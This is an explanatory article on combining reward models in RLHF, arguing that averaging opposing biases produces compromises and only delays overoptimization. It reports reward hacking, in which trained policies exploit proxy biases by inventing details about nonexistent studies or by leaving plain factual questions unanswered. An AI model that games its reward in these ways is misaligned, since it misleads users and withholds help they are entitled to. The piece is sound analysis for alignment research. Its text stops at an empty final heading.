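# Why ensembles of biased reward models produce compromises instead of cancelling bias

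## Reward models, their biases and the case for combining them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of methods that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model (called the policy) to write responses that score well.

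Some of a reward model's errors are systematic. One model overrates long answers, while another overrates answers that agree with the user. A common remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, hoping that opposite biases cancel. Whether they do depends on how the scores are produced and how training uses them.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it turns scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

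P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to fit such a model. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to reduce the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the comparisons.

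Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine where zero lies. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify the true reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 3 therefore means little by itself, and two reward models can give very different scores while agreeing on every comparison.

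### How the score shapes the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of outputs but leaves the policy's weights the same. Researchers measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper bound. Choosing among 256 responses gives a divergence of about 4.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 10.

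Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. Its usual objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, π_ref. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 include this KL penalty. The objective has an exact optimum:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and the results are divided by their total so that they sum to one. A shift in the scores that depends only on the prompt multiplies the result for every response to that prompt by the same factor, so the division cancels it.

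The scale of the scores affects the resulting policy. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.5. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

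### Overoptimization

Up to a point, higher scores come with better responses. Past that point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the score it was trained to raise doesn't accurately measure quality.

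Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense with a design that researchers still use. They let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team fitted smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold reward along the way. It rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, they found

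- for best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, b shrank as the proxies grew while a hardly changed, so larger proxies peaked later and higher. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, with the policy halting sooner on the same curve. They warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

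These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but the problem persists with newer ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization. Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy, because where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power.

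The shape of the curve varies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the classic rise and fall for rewards based on written checklists instead of a fitted model. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that gold reward leveled off under a KL penalty instead of collapsing, but between 41% and 66% of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites similar degradation in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

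### Random error and bias

Leaving aside the arbitrary shift, the score from reward model i has three parts:

r_i(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_i(x, y) + ε_i(x, y)

Here q is true quality and b_i is the model's bias, which is error that depends on some feature f of the response, such as its length. The remaining error, ε_i, has no pattern.

The two kinds of error behave differently under optimization. Gao and colleagues showed that when noise is the only error, and quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises with the score at a slope of Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(ε)). With equal variances, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality, and the rest is noise. This makes optimization less efficient, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so noise of this kind cannot make expected quality fall as optimization continues.

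Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn they saw mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data and the proxy learned to reward length itself, training would follow this bias and push the policy towards ever longer answers, well past the point where extra words help. The damage an error does depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimization favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a harmless example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its score is wrong on every response, but best-of-n loses nothing by using it because the ranking is unchanged.

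### Biases in current reward models

Better reward models still have these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on the DeBERTa architecture and four newer ones at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without becoming wrong. Each problem came with an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model free of length bias would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was concise or verbose. To test for overconfidence, they put a phrase of doubt before the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. To test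 for sycophancy, they took questions that the reward model could already judge correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the model preferred the response that agreed with the user.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, verbose | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
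| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The length test found biases in opposite directions. DeBERTa does no better than chance on concise solutions, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for verbosity and hardly any mathematical skill. The four newer models underrate the verbose version, AllenAI-Llama-8B by 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The reversal may be limited to this kind of test, because all five models still tend to score longer responses higher on the broader prompts of RewardBench 2. The rank correlations there range from 0.27 to 0.61, though some of this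 association may reflect real quality.

The models also differ on list order, with DeBERTa favouring the last option and the other four favouring the first. All five err in the same direction on hedging and on sycophancy. The researchers also found a weaker sensitivity to writing style. Scores correlate with how typical a text is of a particular language model, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in individual cases.

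Preference models also disagree about formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared responses that were identical except for one formatting element. The version with emoji won 97% of the time under one preference model and 15% under another. A reward model can pick up such a bias from very little data. When list-favouring examples were added as 0.7% of a training set, the win rate of lists under the resulting reward model rose from 51% to 77.5%.

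These preferences would not be biases if people shared them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asking people and models to choose between responses. The models disagreed with the human majority in about 40% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

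In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, two proxies with the same accuracy, 79.8% on unseen comparisons, led to different failures, so a developer could not have predicted from accuracy which failure to expect. Neither proxy checks facts. The one built on the Qwen model gives higher scores to confident specifics, while the one built on Llama gives higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training.

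### One target or several

Developers combine reward models for two different reasons, often using the same weighted sum for both. In an ensemble proper, every member estimates the same q. If two members disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, and developers combine them to get a more accurate estimate.

In the other case, the members measure different things that people want, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A full answer to a dangerous question may deserve a high score on the first and a low score on the second, and both scores can be correct. The developer then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, combines ratings of this kind. GPT-4 rates each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average rating counts as preferred.

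How to evaluate a combination of reward models depends on its purpose. If the models represent different targets, the combination is judged by the objective frontier, the set of policies for which no objective can be raised without lowering another. On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, this frontier is the upper right edge of what is achievable, and changing the models' weights moves the policy along it. If the models are estimates of the same target, the combination is judged by the reward–KL curve, which plots gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy. An ensemble helps if its curve rises higher or turns down later. These curves should be compared using the same optimization method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for a similar gain.

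A policy can improve on one measure without improving on the other. A later peak on the reward–KL curve lets developers optimize longer before quality drops, but it doesn't show whether the policy could be more helpful at the same level of harmlessness. A policy can also reach the frontier of two reward models' scores without being any better, because those scores contain errors. Suppose one model's score rises with every added word and the other's falls. Then a 50-word answer and a 2,000-word answer are both on the frontier, whichever length readers prefer, because any change in length raises one score and lowers the other.

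### The case for averaging

The hope behind many ensembles is that if one model overrates long answers and another underrates them, their average should be fair. It is easy to make this precise. Let f be length, measured from the typical response to the prompt, and let two reward models on the same scale have equal and opposite biases of strength k:

r_A = q + k·f and r_B = q − k·f

Their average is (r_A + r_B) / 2 = q, so the biases cancel exactly. The combined score ranks all responses by true quality, regardless of their length or the amount of optimization.

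The idea has good arguments behind it. Averaging reduces random error, since the mean of J independent errors of equal variance has only 1/J of that variance, and extending this from random error to bias seems a small step. Opposite biases also exist, as the results on length, list order and emoji show, so a developer could pick suitable members from published models. Lambert lists ensembles among the mitigations for overoptimization.

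Averaging also requires less knowledge than repairing each model. Correcting a length bias requires knowing that it exists and how large it is. The correction may overshoot, as it seems to have done in the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, or it may push the policy towards a different bias, as Lamparth and colleagues found when a length penalty made answers shorter but overconfident. Averaging requires neither a list of biases nor new human labels. It also appears to remove the incentive to exploit length, because whatever a policy gains from the first model by adding a hundred words, it loses from the second, so it can raise its score only by writing a better answer.

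## Predicting what an average does to opposing biases

The mirror-image pair behind the case for averaging is one possibility among several. To see the others, leave random error aside and write each member's score as r_i = q + b_i. The mean of J scores is then

r̄(x, y) = q(x, y) + b̄(x, y), where b̄ = (b₁ + … + b_J) / J

The outcome depends on b̄, the average bias. If b̄ is the same for every response to a prompt, it doesn't affect how responses compare, so training on the average gives the same policy as training on true quality, q. If b̄ varies between responses, training favours those where it is high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also separates offsets that belong to the prompt from errors that depend on the response. A varying b̄ preserves the ranking only if q + b̄ still rises with q, for example when the members only exaggerate the gap between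 good and bad answers.

### Equal, unequal and unrelated biases

Biases of equal strength and opposite sign, +k·f and −k·f, average to zero. Position bias comes close to this ideal in LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses, often in place of a reward model. One judge may favour the first response in its prompt and another the last. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulates such judges and recommends a small panel with "symmetrically opposing biases" over a larger or uniformly strong one. The advice suits position bias because a response's quality never depends on its position, so the panel should have no net preference for the first slot on any prompt. Length bias is harder to handle this way because some questions need longer answers than others.

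Opposite biases also tend to differ in strength. If one is +k_A·f and the other is −k_B·f, their average is (k_A − k_B)/2 · f. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how much bias differs among five judge models released in 2024 and 2025. The length test used 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would call a tie. A second test compared markdown-formatted answers with plain prose that had the same content. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer (or formatted) answer minus the share for the other one.

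| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Mean of the five | +0.18 | +0.53 |

The bottom row is the net preference of a panel that consults one of the five judges at random. On length, the two negative values offset only a little of the three positive ones. Pairing Llama with Claude, the two extremes, gives (0.44 − 0.12)/2 = 0.16, which is much less bias than Llama alone but more than Claude alone.

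The average of two opposite biases is smaller than the weaker one only if the stronger is less than three times as large. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) derived this threshold for pairs of human estimates in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, and the algebra is the same for reward models. Llama's bias is 3.7 times Claude's, so averaging the two leaves more bias than Claude has alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash has twice Claude's bias, and averaging those two leaves a bias of 0.06, less than either has alone.

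Many biases don't oppose each other at all. Suppose one member overrates length and another overrates lists:

r_A = q + k·f₁ and r_B = q + k·f₂, so r̄ = q + (k/2)·f₁ + (k/2)·f₂

Each bias remains at half strength, so the policy now has two ways to raise its score without writing a better answer, and each raises it half as much as before. A bias that all members share remains at full strength. This happens in the markdown column, where all five values are positive, so no weighted average of them can be zero unless it subtracts some judge's verdicts. Most of this preference seems to be bias, because two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

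A net bias of zero can mislead too. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) correlated response length with score for a panel of four judges on summarization, question answering, coding and reasoning tasks. The correlation was −0.177 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and +0.234 for SmolLM2, a small open model. For the panel's average score it was +0.010, with a confidence interval that included zero. They conclude that the panel cancels length bias. But this correlation pools thousands of evaluations, so a panel that overrated length on half the prompts and underrated it on the other half could produce the same result and still rank answers wrongly on every prompt. Zero is also the wrong target if the better answers in the sample were longer.

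### Two preferred lengths

An example with numbers shows how that can happen. Reward model A gives its highest score to answers of 400 words and reward model B to answers of 100 words, whatever the prompt. Both scores fall with the square of the distance from the preferred length. Writing ℓ for the length of an answer,

r_A = −(ℓ − 400)² and r_B = −(ℓ − 100)², so r̄ = −(ℓ − 250)² − 22,500

The constant at the end is the same for every answer, so it has no effect. The ensemble is therefore equivalent to a single reward model with a preferred length of 250 words.

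Let L be the length that a prompt calls for, with q = −(ℓ − L)². Subtracting q from each score gives the biases, which, apart from constants, are 2(400 − L)·ℓ for A and 2(100 − L)·ℓ for B. Their average is 2(250 − L)·ℓ. For any L between 100 and 400, A overrates extra words and B underrates them, so a developer who tested the two models would report opposing biases. These biases cancel only when L is 250. The average still overrates extra words when L is below 250 and underrates them when L is above 250.

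Suppose that half of the prompts need 50 words (a capital city, a conversion of units) and half need 700 (a comparison of two treaties):

| Reward model | Preferred length | Error on 50-word prompts | Error on 700-word prompts | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 350 too long | 300 too short | 106,250 | 325 |
| B | 100 | 50 too long | 600 too short | 181,250 | 325 |
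| Average of A and B | 250 | 200 too long | 450 too short | 121,250 | 325 |

The average is wrong on every prompt. B does better on the short prompts and A on the long ones, and A has the lower squared error over the whole set. Different weights would barely help, because the best fixed length for this mixture, 375 words, still has a mean squared error of 105,625. Neither member's preferred length changes with the prompt, so no combination of the two can produce one that does.

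Real reward models do respond to the prompt, at least partly. Let each member put weight s on its fixed target t_i and weight 1 − s on the right length L. Its score then peaks at (1 − s)L + s·t_i, and the average of the members peaks at

(1 − s)·L + s·t̄, where t̄ is the mean of the targets

With s = 0.2, the ensemble of A and B prefers 90 words where 50 would be right and 610 where 700 would be right. All the errors in the table shrink to a fifth and all the squared errors to a twenty-fifth, so the order of the three models stays the same. Averaging replaces the two fixed targets with one but leaves s unchanged. Both members pull answers towards a standard length, making short ones longer and long ones shorter, and they share this error even though their targets lie on opposite sides of the middle.

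In tests, a model of this kind would favour longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested may be examples, since their length preference on mathematics prompts was the opposite of their preference on general prompts. A model's average length bias across prompts is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model with the opposite bias.

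### The gain over a typical member

In the table, the average has a lower squared error than A and B have on average, which is 143,750. The difference is 22,500, the same number as the constant in the combined score. This is an instance of the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s. For any set of targets t_i and any right answer L,

(t̄ − L)² = mean of (t_i − L)² − mean of (t_i − t̄)²

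In words, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. Each member's error can be written as (t_i − t̄) + (t̄ − L). Squaring this and averaging over members gives the identity, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero and the cross term vanishes. For A and B the spread is 150² = 22,500, and 143,750 − 22,500 = 121,250. The identity also holds with unequal weights. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to panels of AI forecasters and notes that it extends to other measures of error, such as the logarithmic score.

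So when members disagree, their average always has a lower squared error than the typical member. This holds without any assumption about where the biases come from. The guarantee doesn't extend to the best member, which may do better than the average, as A does here.

The spread also does not depend on the right answer, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) points out. A and B are 300 words apart whether a prompt needs 250 words or 2,000, and the average's squared error is 22,500 lower than the typical member's in both cases. Yet the average is exactly right in the first case and 1,750 words off in the second. Afrin and Shihab prove the corresponding result for reward scores. Adding any function of the response to true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves every score unchanged. Any number of different truths are therefore compatible with the same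 scores, and a developer who has only the scores cannot tell how large the shared error is.

### Bracketing

Research on combining human estimates gives a more useful test of when averaging works, which is whether the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll (2006) call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Herzog and Hertwig illustrate it with a true value of 100. Estimates of 110 and 120 have errors of 10 and 20, and their average of 115 has an error of 15, which is no better on average than picking one at random. Estimates of 110 and 80 also have errors of 10 and 20, but their average of 95 has an error of only 5.

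Bracketing explains the last column of the table. Neither 50 nor 700 lies between the targets of 100 and 400, so both members err in the same direction on every prompt. Averaging them therefore doesn't reduce the mean absolute error, which is 325 words for all three models. Squared error appears to improve because squaring gives large misses more weight, and the average avoids the largest ones.

On a prompt that needs 200 words, the correct length does lie between the two targets. A misses by 200 words, B by 100 and the average by only 50. The average beats both members on any prompt that needs between 175 and 325 words. Outside that range, one of the two members does better alone. An ensemble of these two models therefore suits a product whose questions mostly need answers of about 200 words, but not the mixture of very short and very long answers above.

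Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. When the same person guessed again, the two guesses bracketed the true date 8% of the time, and averaging them improved accuracy by 0.3%. When people first considered why their original guess might be wrong, the figures rose to 14% and 4.1%. For guesses from two different people, they were 18% and 7.1%. Even two different people erred in the same direction about four times out of five, presumably because they had learned much of the same history.

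A developer who can't tell which member is best still has a good reason to average. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared a crowd's average with one member drawn at random and found that the average does better under a wide range of conditions, including when the members are biased. The paper also reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which researchers had deliberately biased the participants. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still beat its individual members. Picking the best member is better only if one can identify it with near certainty.

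Developers of reward models are often in this position. The two proxies in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, were equally accurate but failed in quite different ways. Choosing blindly between A and B gives an expected squared error of 143,750, while averaging them gives a certain squared error of 121,250, so averaging is a sensible hedge. Larrick and Soll found that people tend to undervalue averaging, wrongly believing that an average is only as accurate as the typical estimate. People who hope an ensemble will remove bias make the opposite mistake, assuming that an estimate better than the typical member's must be correct.

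### What training does with the remaining bias

Training searches for high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates, so a small average bias can grow into a large change in behaviour. Estimates of a date are different, because averaging them doesn't change the estimates themselves.

A simple model shows how fast. Under the starting policy, let quality q and the features f₁, …, f_J be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Member i overrates its own feature with strength k, so r_i = q + k·f_i. The policy that maximizes score under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(m·z) moves its mean from 0 to m and leaves its variance alone, so the effect of training is easy to read off:

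- with one member, mean quality rises to 1/β and the mean of its feature drifts to k/β
- with the average of J members, mean quality again rises to 1/β, and the mean of each of the J features drifts to k/(Jβ)

The total squared drift is k²/β² in the first case and J · k²/(J²β²) = k²/(Jβ²) in the second. The ensemble's policy drifts in J directions instead of one, but it drifts 1/J as far in each, so the squared total is 1/J as large.

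Suppose now that the features do harm when they become extreme, and that no member has learned this because the starting policy rarely produces such responses. Let the true value of a response be q − c·(f₁² + … + f_J²). Relative to the starting policy, average true value is then

1/β − c·k²/(J·β²)

It rises at first, because the gain in quality is proportional to 1/β and the harm to its square. It peaks at 1/β = J/(2ck²) with a height of J/(4ck²), and returns to its starting level at twice that pressure. Adding members with separate biases thus makes the peak come J times later and J times higher. With k = 1 and c = ½:

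| Optimization pressure (1/β) | True value, one member | True value, four members with separate biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 |
| 8 | −24 | 0 |

True value peaks at a KL divergence of 1 nat with one member and 10 nats with four. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true value follows a curve of the form d(a − b·d), the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. The ensemble lowers b, and it raises a slightly because less of the policy's divergence goes to useless features. But b stays above zero for any finite number of members J, so true value eventually falls.

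If all the members overrate the same feature, the average has the same bias as each of them, and the one-member column applies whatever J is. Most real ensembles will have both shared and separate biases. If every member has a shared bias of strength k_s as well as its own bias of strength k, the squared drift is (k_s² + k²/J)/β². Afrin and Shihab derive the same pattern for the variance of the average's error, which is the variance of the shared part plus 1/J of the variance of the separate parts. The shared part limits how far adding members can delay the peak. If it accounts for a quarter of each member's squared bias, no number of members can delay the peak more than fourfold. The first few additions bring most of the benefit. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found this for panels of two to five judges rating sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell with every added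 judge, and the largest drop was from one judge to two.

In this model, averaging two members with opposing biases delays the peak more than averaging two with separate biases, even when the opposing biases are far from cancelling. Suppose two members err on the same feature, one with strength k and the other with strength −k/2. Their average has a bias of k/4, which delays the peak sixteenfold compared with the first member alone and fourfold compared with the second. Averaging two members with separate biases of strength k delays the peak only twofold. This agrees with the finding of Davis-Stober and colleagues that the best person to add to a crowd is one whose errors run opposite to everyone else's. A developer who finds members with opposing biases can therefore delay the peak a good deal, but it will still occur unless the biases cancel exactly.

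Best-of-n follows a similar rule. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the errors are not heavy-tailed, the average error of the selected response is at most √(2v·log n) above the prompt's offset, where v is roughly the variance of the ensemble's error. Averaging two members with independent errors halves v, so the pair's bound for choosing among 256 responses equals one member's bound for 16.

They also tried this on real models, using school mathematics problems for which a small language model had written up to 32 answers each. A panel of five evaluators chose a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for a single evaluator. The panel's scores for the chosen answers were also less inflated. But about 37% of the problems had a correct answer available, so the panel missed most of the problems it could have got right. The test was small, with 120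 problems and a weak model writing the answers, but it fits the theory in that averaging reduced inflated scores more clearly than it improved the choice of answer.

Experiments with reinforcement learning are consistent with this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that an ensemble almost always beat a single reward model. But even with aggregation rules more conservative than the mean, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline entirely.

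### Whether any weighting can recover the truth

An unequal average may remove bias that an equal average leaves. Suppose that each reward is linear in a list of response features, so that member i is a vector w_i with one entry per feature, and true quality is another vector, w*. The weighted sums of the members' vectors, with non-negative weights, form a cone. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that, once the components that make no difference to any policy are removed, two rewards rank all policies the same way only if the angle between them is zero. Some weighting of the members therefore recovers true quality exactly if w* lies inside the cone or on its edge, and otherwise none does.

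Two features are enough to see the possibilities. Let the first entry be correctness and the second length, with the truth at (1, 0).

- Members (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the truth midway between them, so equal weights recover it.
- Members (1, 1) and (1, −0.2) also have the truth in their cone, but equal weights give (1, 0.4). Recovering it takes weights of one sixth and five sixths, and a developer can find these only by measuring both biases.
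- Members (1, 1) and (1, 0.2) both overrate length. The truth is outside the cone, and the best choice is to use the second member alone.

Each additional feature makes the condition harder to meet. With two members, the biases must lie along one line and point in opposite directions. If one model overrates length, the other underrates it, and both underrate hedging, no weights remove both errors. In general, when the members' biases extend over D features without any special alignment, their cone can contain the truth only if there are at least D + 1 members, and even then it may not. The cone cannot contain the truth if every member overrates the same feature. Markdown is such a feature for the five judges that Soumik tested, as are hedging and agreement with the user for the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

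An average that misses the cone can still be useful, because a smaller angle to the truth helps. In the model with separate biases, the angle between the truth and the average of J members has a tangent of k/√J. With k = 1, the angle is 45 degrees for one member and 27 degrees for four.

Karwowski and colleagues explain how any remaining angle between the flawed reward and the true reward affects training. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces and corners. Training on a flawed reward starts inside the solid and moves straight in that reward's direction, which also raises true reward as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along it. Moving in this new direction may lower true reward, and with enough optimization the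 policy ends at the corner where the flawed reward is highest. In about 30,000 runs on small artificial environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19% of cases, and this happened less often when the angle was small.

They also derived a stopping rule that prevents any such fall if an upper limit on the angle is known. It prevented every fall in their tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. Language models are far more complicated than these environments, and the angle between a reward model and human judgment is hard to measure, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a practical method.

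### When a policy settles in the middle

Whether averaging opposing biases produces a compromise depends on the shape of the rewards. In the length example, the average reward peaked at 250 words, midway between 100 and 400, because the loss was squared. If the loss is instead the absolute distance, so that r_A = −|ℓ − 400| and r_B = −|ℓ − 100|, each additional word between 100 and 400 adds one point to A's score and subtracts one from B's. The average is then constant over that range, and other influences, such as the tendencies of the starting policy, determine the length.

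If A has a weight of 51% and B has a weight of 49%, each additional word between 100 and 400 adds 0.51 points through A and subtracts 0.49 through B, so the combined score keeps rising up to 400 words. With enough optimization, the policy adopts A's preferred length, just as it would without B. With squared loss, the same weights move the preferred length only from 250 to 253 words.

Under absolute distance, each word that brings the answer closer to A's target raises A's score by the same amount at 399 words as at 101, so a slight advantage for one member decides which target the policy moves toward. Under squared loss, the last words before A's target barely raise A's score but lower B's by more and more, so the policy stops in between. The linear biases at the start of this section resemble absolute distance because each added word has the same effect on the score. If some length bias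 remains after averaging and nothing else in the score opposes it, the policy keeps making answers longer until the KL penalty holds it back.

Choosing an extreme can be the right decision. Suppose a reader wants 400 words with a probability of 51% and 100 words with a probability of 49%, and the developer must choose between a 400-word answer and a 250-word compromise. If the reader's annoyance grows in proportion to the distance from the length they wanted, 400 words is slightly better, with an expected error of 147 words against 150. If annoyance grows with the square of the distance, the compromise is much better, with an expected squared error of 22,500 against 44,100. If an answer is useful only when it is within 50 words of what the reader wanted, 400 words succeeds about half the time, while 250 words never does.

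## Choosing members: do their errors oppose, differ or coincide?

Averaging removes opposite errors and keeps shared ones, so a developer choosing members has to know how their errors are related. The usual measure is ρ, the correlation between two members' errors across responses. It is −1 if one member overrates exactly what the other underrates, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they overrate the same responses.

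### Correlation and the error of the average

Let e_i be the error of member i, r_i − q, measured from its average over the responses to a prompt, so that offsets with no effect on the ranking drop out. This error includes bias as well as noise. Suppose that every member's error has variance σ² and that the average correlation between pairs of members is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

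Var(ē) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Members with independent errors would give σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would do as well as the correlated ones:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The table below shows the formulas' results for two members. The last column is the spread, the expected squared distance of the two scores from their mean.

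| Correlation ρ | How the errors relate | Error variance of the average | Effective number | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | exactly opposite | 0 | unlimited | σ² |
| −0.5 | mostly opposed | 0.25σ² | 4 | 0.75σ² |
| 0 | unrelated | 0.5σ² | 2 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.4 | partly shared | 0.7σ² | 1.4 | 0.3σ² |

Biases cancel only if the members' errors oppose each other, as in the top row, and this gets harder to achieve as the ensemble grows. If two members both err in the opposite direction from a third, they err in the same direction as each other. A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't fall below −1/(J − 1), which is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten.

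With positive correlation, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many members a developer adds. At ρ = 0.4 the limit is 2.5.

A pair with opposing biases need not have a negative correlation overall. Suppose one member overrates length with strength k, the other underrates it with strength k, and both underrate hedged answers with strength h. If length and hedging are unrelated and equally variable, then

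ρ = (h² − k²) / (h² + k²)

When h = k, the average has no length bias but keeps the full hedging bias, even though the members' errors have zero correlation, as unrelated errors would. At ρ = 0.4, up to 30% of each member's error variance could still come from exactly opposing biases. A developer who cares about a particular feature should measure the bias on that feature, because the overall correlation may not reveal it.

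### Correlations measured in practice

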